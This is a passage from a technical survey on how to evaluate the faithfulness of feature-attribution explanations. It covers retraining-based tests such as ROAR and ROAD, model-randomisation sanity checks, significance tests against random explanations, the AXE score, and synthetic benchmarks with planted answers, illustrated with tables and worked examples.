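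They fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking would have scored well on a deletion test. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until those 12 features, 75% of the total, were gone.

The result supports ROAR less firmly than it seems. The shared noise is about ten times as large as the signal, and a linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate that noise and subtract it. The best-fitting model therefore gives those features nonzero weights, and overwriting them removes inputs it relied on. A retrained model can do without them because it can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. ROAR correctly identified which features in the data carry information about the label, but the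 deletion test gave a more accurate account of the original model.

### Common methods against random pixels

Each method had to beat two controls that use nothing from the network: a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel filter, which is a fixed formula that highlights edges. The figures below are accuracies on ImageNet. A good heatmap should have a low number in the middle column and a high one in the right column.

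| Ranking | Top 90% of pixels removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from several noisy copies of the image before averaging them.

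Gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random pixel selection when pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues say this holds at every level of removal, although their figures show guided backpropagation slightly ahead of random when only 10% of pixels are removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, was no better. SmoothGrad-Squared and the closely related VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients, beat both controls by a wide margin on all three datasets.

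Methods such as integrated gradients did poorly despite their careful mathematical justification. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) attributes the poor results to an unrealistic assumption in ROAR. The reverse test, shown in the right-hand column of the table, gives another reason to doubt ROAR's ranking. The ten per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared ranks highest were no more useful to a new network than a random ten per cent, while those chosen by integrated gradients were clearly more useful. Hooker and colleagues set the reverse test aside because its scores fell in a narrow range. Still, the two versions favour different methods, so it is hard to interpret either ranking as a ranking by faithfulness.

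Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image. They left it to future work to explain why this helps.

### What retraining gives up

The network being explained is used only to produce the heatmaps, and every accuracy figure comes from a new network. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR to compare attribution methods, observes that the score is therefore more a measure of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

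A retrained model may rely on different features from the original. For the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, a faithful heatmap marks the tag. If a researcher deletes the tag from every picture and retrains, the new network can learn to recognise horses by their shape, and accuracy may hardly fall. The heatmap would then get a poor score even though it correctly showed what the original classifier used.

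Hooker and colleagues anticipated this objection. If accuracy falls, they argue, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, either the original network got no useful information from those pixels, and the explanation method's low score is correct, or the image contains the same information elsewhere. They accept that this redundancy can hide an important feature, so they measure accuracy at many levels of removal and look for a sudden drop when the last copy is removed.

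But accuracy drops early only if the heatmap ranks all the copies highly, which a faithful heatmap may not do. Suppose that two features are identical copies of the label, and the network uses only one of them. A faithful heatmap ranks that feature first but need not rank the unused copy above pure noise. The unused copy may then be removed last, and the retrained model's accuracy stays perfect until then. A heatmap that wrongly ranks both copies highly gets a better score.

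Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as a decision stump (a decision tree with a single question). If two inputs would serve equally well and the stump uses only one of them, a random ranking of the inputs can beat the best possible ranking. Recomputing the importances after each retraining would fix this, but it was not feasible at their scale. They consider it unnecessary for deep networks because every input can contribute to the output. This argument is weak, since an input that can contribute may still contribute almost nothing.

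### Masks that give away the class

Retraining also creates a problem that ordinary deletion does not have. If all the deleted pixels have the same colour, the new network may be able to infer the class from their position. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the deleted patch is on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The new network can classify the images by locating the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

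They make the argument precise with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are gone, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. ROAR is meant to measure $I(C;x' \mid M)$, the information in the surviving pixels once the mask is known. $I(C;M)$ is the information in the mask by itself. The last term is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known. If the fill colour makes the mask visible, that term is zero, so nothing is subtracted from $I(C;M)$. In the left-or-right example, with the object completely deleted, the surviving pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes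 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training networks on the masks alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained on masks from one version of integrated gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for networks trained on full images.

To fix this, they make the deletions hard to detect. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve for all the missing values together. They then add a little noise so that a network cannot detect an exact average. A generative model hid the deletions even better, but it sometimes added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's coat.

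The new fill changed how well different versions of the test agreed. The table gives rank correlations between orderings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10.

| Versions compared | Flat colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first vs least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first vs least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
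| With vs without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to how the attribution methods ranked, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. ROAD also scores the original network, so it avoids the objection that ROAR scores the wrong model.

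The gain in agreement did not fully carry over to the larger photographs of Food-101. Retraining could still be skipped, since the rankings of the methods with and without it had a correlation of 0.81. But without retraining, as in ROAD, agreement between the two removal orders fell from 0.32 when a flat colour replaced the removed pixels to −0.03 when neighbour averages did. Rong and colleagues point out that the curves on this dataset lie close together, so small differences can reorder the methods, and that perfect agreement may not be desirable. Agreement is also limited evidence because two versions of a test can share the same bias.

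### Compact masks score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, describe a bias of this kind. Their first example has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each an independent coin flip, and the label is $X_1$. The attribution gives a score of 2 to the feature that the model treats as important and 1 to the other. ROAR removes the top-ranked half of the features, which is one feature here.

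| Feature the model relies on | Attribution | Feature removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | (2, 1) | $X_1$ | 50% |
| $X_2$ | (1, 2) | $X_2$ | 100% |

If both cases are equally likely, the average accuracy is 75%. If we replace the first score with the sum of the two, and the second with slightly less than the sum, both attributions become (3, 2.9) and no longer contain any information about the model. ROAR then removes $X_1$ every time, and accuracy is always 50%. Lower accuracy counts as better, so these uninformative attributions score better than the originals.

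The example is artificial, because a model that relied on $X_2$ would predict the label no better than chance, but it isolates the flaw. The altered attribution scores better because it always identifies the feature that predicts the label in the data, regardless of which feature the model uses.

Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in photographs. They compared two random controls on CUB-200, a collection of pictures of 200 bird species. One control deletes random pixels, and the other deletes a random rectangle of the same total area.

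| Share of image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

The rectangle scores far better on ROAR than the other control, although neither uses any information from the network. A new network can often infer a scattered missing pixel from those around it, but not a whole missing bird.

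This undermines the comparison with random pixels in the original ROAR study, where the successful methods were the ones that removed whole objects. On Birdsnap, the best of them lowered accuracy to 5.20% at 90% removal, compared with 38.12% for random pixels. The two studies used different bird collections and training procedures, so their figures are not directly comparable. But if removing a random rectangle can produce a gap that large, beating random pixels is weak evidence that a compact heatmap is faithful. A fairer control would be a random mask about as compact as the one being tested.

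The same pattern appeared with real heatmaps. Song and colleagues blurred them slightly, or replaced each value with the largest value nearby, and ran the tests again. Neither operation uses the image, the label or the network, so by the data processing inequality, neither can add information about the model. Across 81 comparisons (three datasets, nine kinds of heatmap and three levels of removal), blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 and the ROAD score in 78. Taking the largest nearby value improved them in 74 and 76, respectively.

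ROAR scores also correlated with smoothness among unaltered heatmaps. Across attribution methods, a standard measure of mask roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of removal. Zhang, Li and colleagues had come across the effect by accident in an earlier study, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). Their detailed heatmaps did slightly worse on ROAR than the smooth heatmaps of two other methods, but the difference disappeared when they smoothed their own.

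Some of the gains from blurring may be real. Blurring adds no information to a noisy heatmap, but it might make the ranking more accurate, just as blurring a grainy photograph can make the subject easier to see. The count of 76 also gives tiny and large improvements equal weight. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of spurious gains, because they contain no information about the model for blurring to reveal.

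ROAD probably has the same bias because of how it fills the gaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between a pixel and the one beside it is 0.89, so averaging the neighbours nearly restores an isolated missing pixel. Removing the scattered pixels that a speckled heatmap selects therefore deletes very little information, while the middle of a large hole stays blank or blurred. Hiding the mask from the network does not make masks of different shapes remove equal amounts of information.

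Song and colleagues still see a use for both tests. They advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend reporting the smoothness of the masks next to the scores.

### Fine-tuning once on random masks

ROAR's masks leak information because each new network trains on the masks it will help to score. An alternative is to train on random masks, which are unrelated to the class or to any explanation. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes one such test, Eval-X, which scores explanations with a substitute network trained on images in which each pixel had a one-half chance of being masked.

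*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the network under study. It continues training a copy of the network on images with up to 10% of the pixels removed at random, then uses that one copy to score every explanation. Scoring also removes at most 10% of an image, to keep the test images similar to those in the extra training. Each draw removes a random half of the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, or 10% of the image if that is fewer, and the method averages the fall in accuracy over 50 draws. If an explanation marks 400 pixels in an image of 1,000, half would be 200, so each draw removes only 100 of the 400.

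As intended, the extra training made the network much less sensitive to missing pixels. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, zeroing 10% of the pixels reduced the original network's accuracy from 73.23% to 41.81%, but reduced the fine-tuned copy's accuracy only from 73.10% to 72.97%.

To test whether the score ranks explanations correctly, Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into heatmaps from an established method. This gave them explanations with a known order of quality, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse. The score should fall as the noise rises, so the ideal rank correlation between the two is −1.

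| Test on CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared heatmaps | Grad-CAM heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion without retraining | −0.68 | +0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | +0.99 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | +0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

Grad-CAM builds a coarse, smooth heatmap from the late layers of a network. ROAR ranked these heatmaps almost exactly backwards, rating the noisiest best. F-Fidelity ranked them much better, though not perfectly. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, F-Fidelity scored only −0.26.

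A simple bias toward smooth masks doesn't easily explain the backwards ranking, because noise makes a Grad-CAM heatmap rougher. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the masks leaked information or that some of the retraining did not converge properly. Song and colleagues also found no clear effect of blurring on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth. ROAR seems to have several biases, and which one is strongest depends on the heatmaps and the data.

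The check with added noise assumes that the original heatmap is good. The noise also changes the heatmap's texture along with its accuracy, so a score that only rewarded smoothness could pass. Because the check compares a method only with damaged versions of itself, it gives less assurance about comparisons between two methods whose heatmaps have different shapes.

F-Fidelity is faster than ROAR when there are several explanation methods to compare. With two methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds and ROAR took 7,378. Each further method would add about 550 seconds for F-Fidelity and roughly 3,700 for ROAR, which also needs a heatmap for every training image. For text, Zheng and colleagues found little need for either. Their text models lost only a few points of accuracy when 10% of the words were missing, and ordinary deletion ranked the noisy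 explanations almost perfectly.

The fine-tuned copy is still a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. Zheng and colleagues found that copies trained with more masking coped better with missing pixels but agreed less often with the original, and they chose 10% as a compromise. They also compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from the two networks on a few images and judged them similar by eye. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the two networks rely on the same evidence.

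Removing only some of the features an explanation marks also makes redundancy harder to detect. For example, if a model with 20 inputs outputs $x_1$ OR $x_2$, and both equal 1, the correct explanation marks $x_1$ and $x_2$. F-Fidelity removes half of the marked features, so it removes one of these two, and the other keeps the output at 1. The correct explanation therefore scores zero whichever one is removed, the same as an explanation that marks two irrelevant inputs. Removing both marked features at once would distinguish the two explanations.

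If a network learns to handle missing inputs before anyone explains it, researchers can test explanations by deleting words from that network's input, so the scored network and the explained one are the same. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this for RoBERTa by including masked words in its task-specific training. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and masked texts were no longer out of distribution for the model, according to a statistical test. Like the similar remedy from Hase and colleagues, this method is available only to people who control the training, and it does not make redundant words any easier to score.

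## Checks that need no known answer

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the network and measured how the explanation changed, whereas deletion and retraining tests alter the input and measure how the output changes. If a heatmap looks the same after a researcher replaces everything the network learned with random numbers, it can't be describing what the network learned, and the researcher can conclude this without knowing the correct heatmap.

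### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues computed heatmaps for a trained network, then gave its layers random weights one after another, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. For a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It reached over 95% accuracy on those images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new ones. An explanation that is the same for this network and for a properly trained one can't depend on any real relation between images and labels.

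Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially in both tests. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, however many layers had random weights, and the same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM heatmaps together. Both looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), methods that failed had done well on other scores, so the check can catch problems that those scores miss.

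The verdict on integrated gradients and gradient times input depends on how the researcher measures similarity between heatmaps. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their heatmaps after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score changed little. But when the comparison included plus and minus signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost at once. These methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, and a white digit on a black background always shows up in the heatmap. This may not be a fault, because a black pixel contributes nothing when black is the replacement value.

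Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their heatmaps looked different from those of an untrained network, so both methods passed. In a photograph of a single object, trained and untrained networks may both respond to the same outline, so an unchanged heatmap is hard to interpret.

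A heatmap may also change for an uninteresting reason. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results depend on how the new weights are drawn. It suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients.

Some correct explanations should stay the same when a network's weights are randomised, because they follow from its architecture. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the randomisation test to a weather model in which a direct connection passes the value from six hours earlier at the target location to the output. Randomising the weights elsewhere leaves that connection intact, so a faithful explanation should still highlight the earlier value. The paper adapts the test to this design and calls the result "sensitivity", keeping "faithfulness" for deletion tests.

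An explanation can be sensitive to the weights and still be wrong. If someone turned every gradient heatmap upside down, the heatmaps would change just as much when the weights change, so they would pass the tests, but they would mark the wrong pixels. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the tests only as a way to rule methods out. Sarpong and Commey use them in the same way. In their checklist, they ask researchers to report at least one of these tests, and they say that a method largely insensitive to the weights can't by itself support strong claims about a particular model's reasoning.

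### Testing the scores for consistency

Scores need checking too, but testing directly whether a score measures faithfulness would require knowing the correct explanations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues instead tested whether scores were consistent. They borrowed the idea from psychological testing, where a test that gives inconsistent results can't be valid, though a consistent one may still measure the wrong thing.

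They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 and used three scores to compare four attribution methods and an edge detector. The first was Samek and colleagues' AOPC, which removes the most important pixels first. The second removed the least important pixels first, so a smaller fall in the classifier's output was better. The third replaced pixels one at a time and correlated each pixel's attribution with the resulting fall in output.

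If a score is consistent, it should rank the methods in much the same order on every image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings for different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The highest value was 0.48, so the rankings disagreed 52% as much as random ones would. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.65 is unreliable. The edge detector inflated even this value, because it regularly ranked near the bottom. Without it, the highest value was 0.37.

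Consistency may be low because the score is noisy or because different methods are better on different images. The gradient, for example, fails where the output is flat, which may happen on some images and not others. Alpha can't distinguish between these two causes, but in either case a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its heatmap for a particular image is good.

The two removal orders also gave nearly opposite rankings. When the dataset's average colour replaced the removed pixels, gradient times input ranked best if the most important pixels were removed first and worst if the least important were removed first. The edge detector was among the best methods when the least important pixels were removed first. Edge-like heatmaps give low scores to flat patches of colour, and replacing a flat patch with the average colour removes little information.

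Part of the reversal came from negative attributions. Gradient times input gives negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the second test removed the most negative pixels first, as if they were the least important. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* finds a related problem in ROAR. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves the strongly negative ones in place, and a retrained network can use them to identify the class.

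Tomsett and colleagues tested one model and present their results as an example of what can go wrong, not as a general estimate. Passing their checks would not validate a score. For example, a score that ranked heatmaps by smoothness would put the same method first on every image if that method always produced the smoothest heatmap.

A harder check, like Zheng and colleagues' test with added noise, is whether a score falls as an explanation gets worse. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) starts with a perfect explanation, the model itself, and compares it with two partly or wholly randomised versions. Of the three scores compared, only the paper's own, SURF, passed. The check catches scores that miss severe damage, but the same researchers designed both the check and SURF. Telling a perfect explanation from a scrambled one is also easier than choosing between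 two reasonable ones.

### Beating random explanations of the same size

Hooker and colleagues compared heatmaps with random pixels, and a significance test can make such a comparison for each prediction. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the top-ranked words of a text, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the model's confidence survives:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

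In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78, "gorgeous seductive" 0.72, and an empty text 0.50. The full text raises the score by 0.28 over the empty text and the two words raise it by 0.22, so the two words retain 79% of the signal. The test then draws 50 random sets of two words. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

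The *p*-value is the share of random sets that do at least as well, with 1 added to the top and bottom of the fraction. Here it is 5/51, or 0.098, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The example is also too short for the test to work well. Five words form only ten pairs, so about five of the 50 random draws will be the explanation itself, and each of those counts as doing at least as well.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. They compared gradients with attention, which is how much weight the model's own attention layers give each word. They removed the unselected words in one of two ways, by deleting them or by substituting words from other texts. The largest gap between the two came on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another:

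| Model and explanation | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2, the choice of removal method changes which explanation wins. The 44-point gap is unusually large, though. On short texts, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points, and in 5 of 28 comparisons changing the removal method moved the win rate across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

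With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method had a win rate below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations "anti-faithful", but about half of them had win rates between 45% and 50%, close to chance. The clearer failures include gradients that ranked words such as "a" above the adjectives in a film review.

The random comparison matters most when removing almost anything changes the output. Basu and Chakraborty also scored steps of written reasoning from larger models. In one case, comprehensiveness was high, at 0.95, but the win rate was only 19% because removing random steps usually did more damage.

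Significance is harder to establish for single predictions. For BERT, the reported rate of significant results was zero in 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and method. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/101. After correction for testing 500 predictions at once, a value that large counts as significant only if at least 50 predictions have it. The rate may therefore be zero because there were too few random sets, even if some explanations did better than those sets.

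Beating random words is still easy. A rule that highlights the adjectives in every film review would probably do it on most sentiment models without examining any of them. That rule would fail the weight-randomisation test. Upside-down heatmaps pass that test but should do badly against random ones, so it makes sense to use both tests. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which describes an instrument for reading a model's neurons, makes two comparisons with chance and says nobody should interpret a reading that fails either one. Its seven other checks only limit how a reading should be used.

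### Predicting the output from the top features

All the removal tests rely on how the model behaves on artificial inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. For example, the developer could build a lending model that uses a protected attribute, such as race, for real applicants but switches to a harmless rule when an input looks artificial. LIME and similar methods query the model on altered copies of an application, so they would report the harmless rule. A removal test also uses altered copies, so it can give that false explanation a high score.

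Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, designed a score called AXE to avoid this. It follows three principles:

- Local contextualisation: the best explanation may differ from one data point to another.
- Model relativism: if two models make similar predictions by different mechanisms, the score should favour different explanations for them.
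- On-manifold evaluation: the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs should not affect the score.

To score an explanation of one prediction, AXE takes the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs. It finds the real data points closest to the original point on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict the model's output for the original point. The more accurate these predictions are, the better the explanation. In the follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), AXE identified the correct explanation 100% of the time for models built to mislead explainers.

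However, features that predict the output need not be the ones the model used. The earlier lending model uses only income. Suppose that everyone in the data with a high income lives in one postcode, and no one else does. The postcode then predicts the model's decisions as well as income does, so an explanation that names postcode gets the same AXE score as one that names income.

This conflicts with the second principle. AXE uses only the model's outputs on the dataset, so two models with the same outputs on it always get the same scores, even if one uses income and the other uses postcode. Telling them apart would require an applicant with a high income and a different postcode, which is the kind of artificial input that the third principle excludes. The models in the fairwashing test did use the protected attribute, so a perfect detection rate there doesn't show how AXE would treat a model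 that doesn't use the attribute but whose decisions correlate with it.

AXE also needs a random control. If a model approves 95% of applicants, an applicant's nearest neighbours on almost any feature will mostly be approvals, so predicting "approved" from them will be right about 95% of the time. An explanation that names irrelevant features could then score well.

### When scores agree

Some researchers have responded to conflicting scores by trying to unify them. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, combine existing perturbation tests into one criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness. It tests whether distortions of the model align with distortions of its explanations. They argue that earlier scores did not account for the curved geometry created by a network's non-linear mapping, and they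 use differential geometry to do so. The criterion needs no threshold and applies to many kinds of explanation, including sparse autoencoders and explanations written by language models. But a score that depends only on how far explanations move would not detect the upside-down heatmaps, because turning them all upside down leaves the distances between them unchanged.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, look for an explanation that is best on all of ten existing scores. Four of the scores correlate the total attribution of the removed features with the change in output. The other six, including deletion and insertion, use only the ranking of the features. Guo and colleagues assume that some attribution achieves the best possible correlation for every collection of feature sets, then argue that this attribution must also be optimal on all ten scores. The slides for the conference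 version, *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (2026), present the existence of such an attribution as proved rather than assumed.

Sometimes no attribution can rank all sets of inputs by how much removing them lowers the output. Take $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2x_3$ again, with all inputs at 1 and replacement values of 0. Removing $x_3$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $x_1$ lowers it by 2, so $x_3$ must have a higher attribution than $x_1$. But removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together lowers the output by 5, while removing $x_2$ and $x_3$ together lowers it by only 3. The pair containing $x_1$ must therefore have the higher total, which contradicts the first condition because it requires $x_1$ to have a higher attribution than $x_3$.

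DeepFaith trains a second network to produce attributions. Guo and colleagues collect examples from existing methods, discard those that do badly on any of the ten scores, and train the network to imitate the rest. They also train it directly to improve the correlation that four of the scores measure. When they compare it with other methods on the same ten scores, it has the best or joint-best average rank in all 12 tasks. This shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. A good average rank can also hide poor results. For one ImageNet model, DeepFaith reached 0.672 on one removal score but only 0.026 on a correlation score whose maximum is 1.

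Once trained, the second network no longer uses the model it explains, so randomising that model's weights would not change the explanations until the second network was retrained.

The ten scores all remove features and measure the output, so they may agree because they share a bias rather than because they track an explanation's true quality. Suppose each of two scores is the sum of true quality, a bias that both share, and independent noise, with variances of 1, 8 and 1. The scores then have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but only about 0.32 with true quality.

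Deletion and insertion agreed in this way on the model $3x_1 + x_2$. Both tests used the same replacement value, and changing it reversed both results.

Tomsett and colleagues' results probably include an example from real images. For the attribution method SHAP, the scores for removing the most important pixels first and the least important pixels first had a correlation of 0.77 across images, even though a high score is good for the first test and bad for the second. The model probably stops assigning some photographs to their original class easily, whichever pixels are removed first, which raises both scores.

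Attribution methods and scores can also share a bias. *Position: XAI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness* argues that popular methods give importance to features unrelated to the quantity being predicted, and that popular faithfulness scores give higher ratings to methods that do this. Whether this is an error depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the data. For example, marking the noise-cancelling features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data as important would be right about the model but misleading about the data.

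Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between deletion and substitution as strong evidence. They checked this on four examples where the gradient had picked "a" over the sentiment words, and both tests gave a win rate of 0%. For their positive cases, the evidence that the explanations were faithful seems to be the high win rates themselves. Deletion and substitution make different mistakes, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two kinds of deletion, but it can't rule out a mistake that both make.

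*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which examines a tool that describes a model's internal states in words, sets a stricter standard. A check must be able to show that the explanation is wrong, and the tool must have had no chance to adapt to that check during training. By that standard, the ten scores used to train DeepFaith can't serve as independent checks on it.

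## Planting the answer in the data or in a simple model

Researchers can plant an answer by generating data from a formula, stamping a mark on every picture of one class, or setting a network's weights by hand. Setting the weights fixes the answer more firmly than using a formula, because the weights determine what the network computes. A formula determines only what predicts the label in the data, and a network trained on that data may use something else.

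### Data generated by a known rule

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library of artificial datasets. In most of its experiments, the features follow a normal distribution with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, and a formula turns the features into a label. An ordinary model then learns to predict the label.

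XAI-Bench scores attributions by their correlation with the exact Shapley values of the trained model, rather than using the formula as its answer key. Computing these values requires the model's average output when some features are fixed and the rest follow their distribution given the fixed ones. Researchers can only estimate this average for real data, but they can calculate it for artificial data because they know the distribution.

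This version of the Shapley value can credit a feature that the model never uses, as with the postcode in the lending example. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 for the input being explained. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and $x_1$ adds the remaining 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$. The other version, which ignores the correlation, gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

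Liu and colleagues would call 1 and 0 "true to the model" and 0.6 and 0.4 "true to the data". They recommend the first for explaining why a model refused a loan, and the second for finding which RNA sequences affect the response to a drug. XAI-Bench can compute both, but its main definitions use the data version.

That choice suits SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for correlated features. In a test with $\rho = 0.5$, SHAPR's attributions had a correlation of 0.930 with the exact Shapley values, compared with 0.810 for SHAP and 0.711 for LIME. Other scores gave different rankings. On artificial data modelled on a wine-quality dataset, SHAPR again matched the Shapley values best (0.945) but had the worst ROAR score. It scored 0.549, below the 0.698 for random attributions, on a measure where higher is better.

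For images, the known answer is usually a region of the picture. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, uses computer-generated scenes and questions about the objects in them, so a correct heatmap should highlight the objects that determine the answer. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, criticise this benchmark because the objects cast shadows. A network could recognise an object partly by its shadow, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would highlight pixels outside the object's outline. With FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds, researchers can redraw a bird without its beak or wings and measure how the model's output changes. This gives them a known answer about the model, not just about the picture.

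### When the model learns a different rule

A network can be perfectly accurate without using everything the researchers planted. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one for each class. Each image had a large object in the centre and a small one near the edge, and either object was enough to identify the class. The network classified both images correctly. It was still always right when shown only the edge objects, but did no better than chance when shown only the central ones. An answer key listing both objects would therefore have been wrong about this network. With one image per class, nothing in the training favoured using both objects, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

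*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) raises the same problem for networks that process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. Benchmarks for these networks often attach a small pattern, such as a ring of nodes, to a larger graph and treat the pattern as the correct explanation. But the trained network may use only part of the pattern, or none of it.

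*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the objection with four features. The label depends only on A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model can be very accurate using only C and D. An explanation that correctly names C and D then scores zero, while one that names A and B gets a perfect score for describing the data rather than the model.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by generating data without such correlations. Their generator produces well-separated clusters of points, makes the features independent within each cluster, and randomly picks which features determine the label there. An unused feature then carries no information about a used one, so they conclude that any accurate model must follow the planted rule.

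This guarantee holds within a cluster, but a model must also identify which cluster a point belongs to. Suppose the label depends on A in one cluster and on C in another, and the clusters differ only in B, which is near −10 in the first and near 10 in the second. For a point in the first cluster, the key lists only A. Yet an accurate model must use B to select the rule, and changing B from −10 to 10 can change its output. A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it gives B a score of zero, which matches the key. A method that replaces B with a value from the other cluster may give B some credit, which would count as an error under the key.

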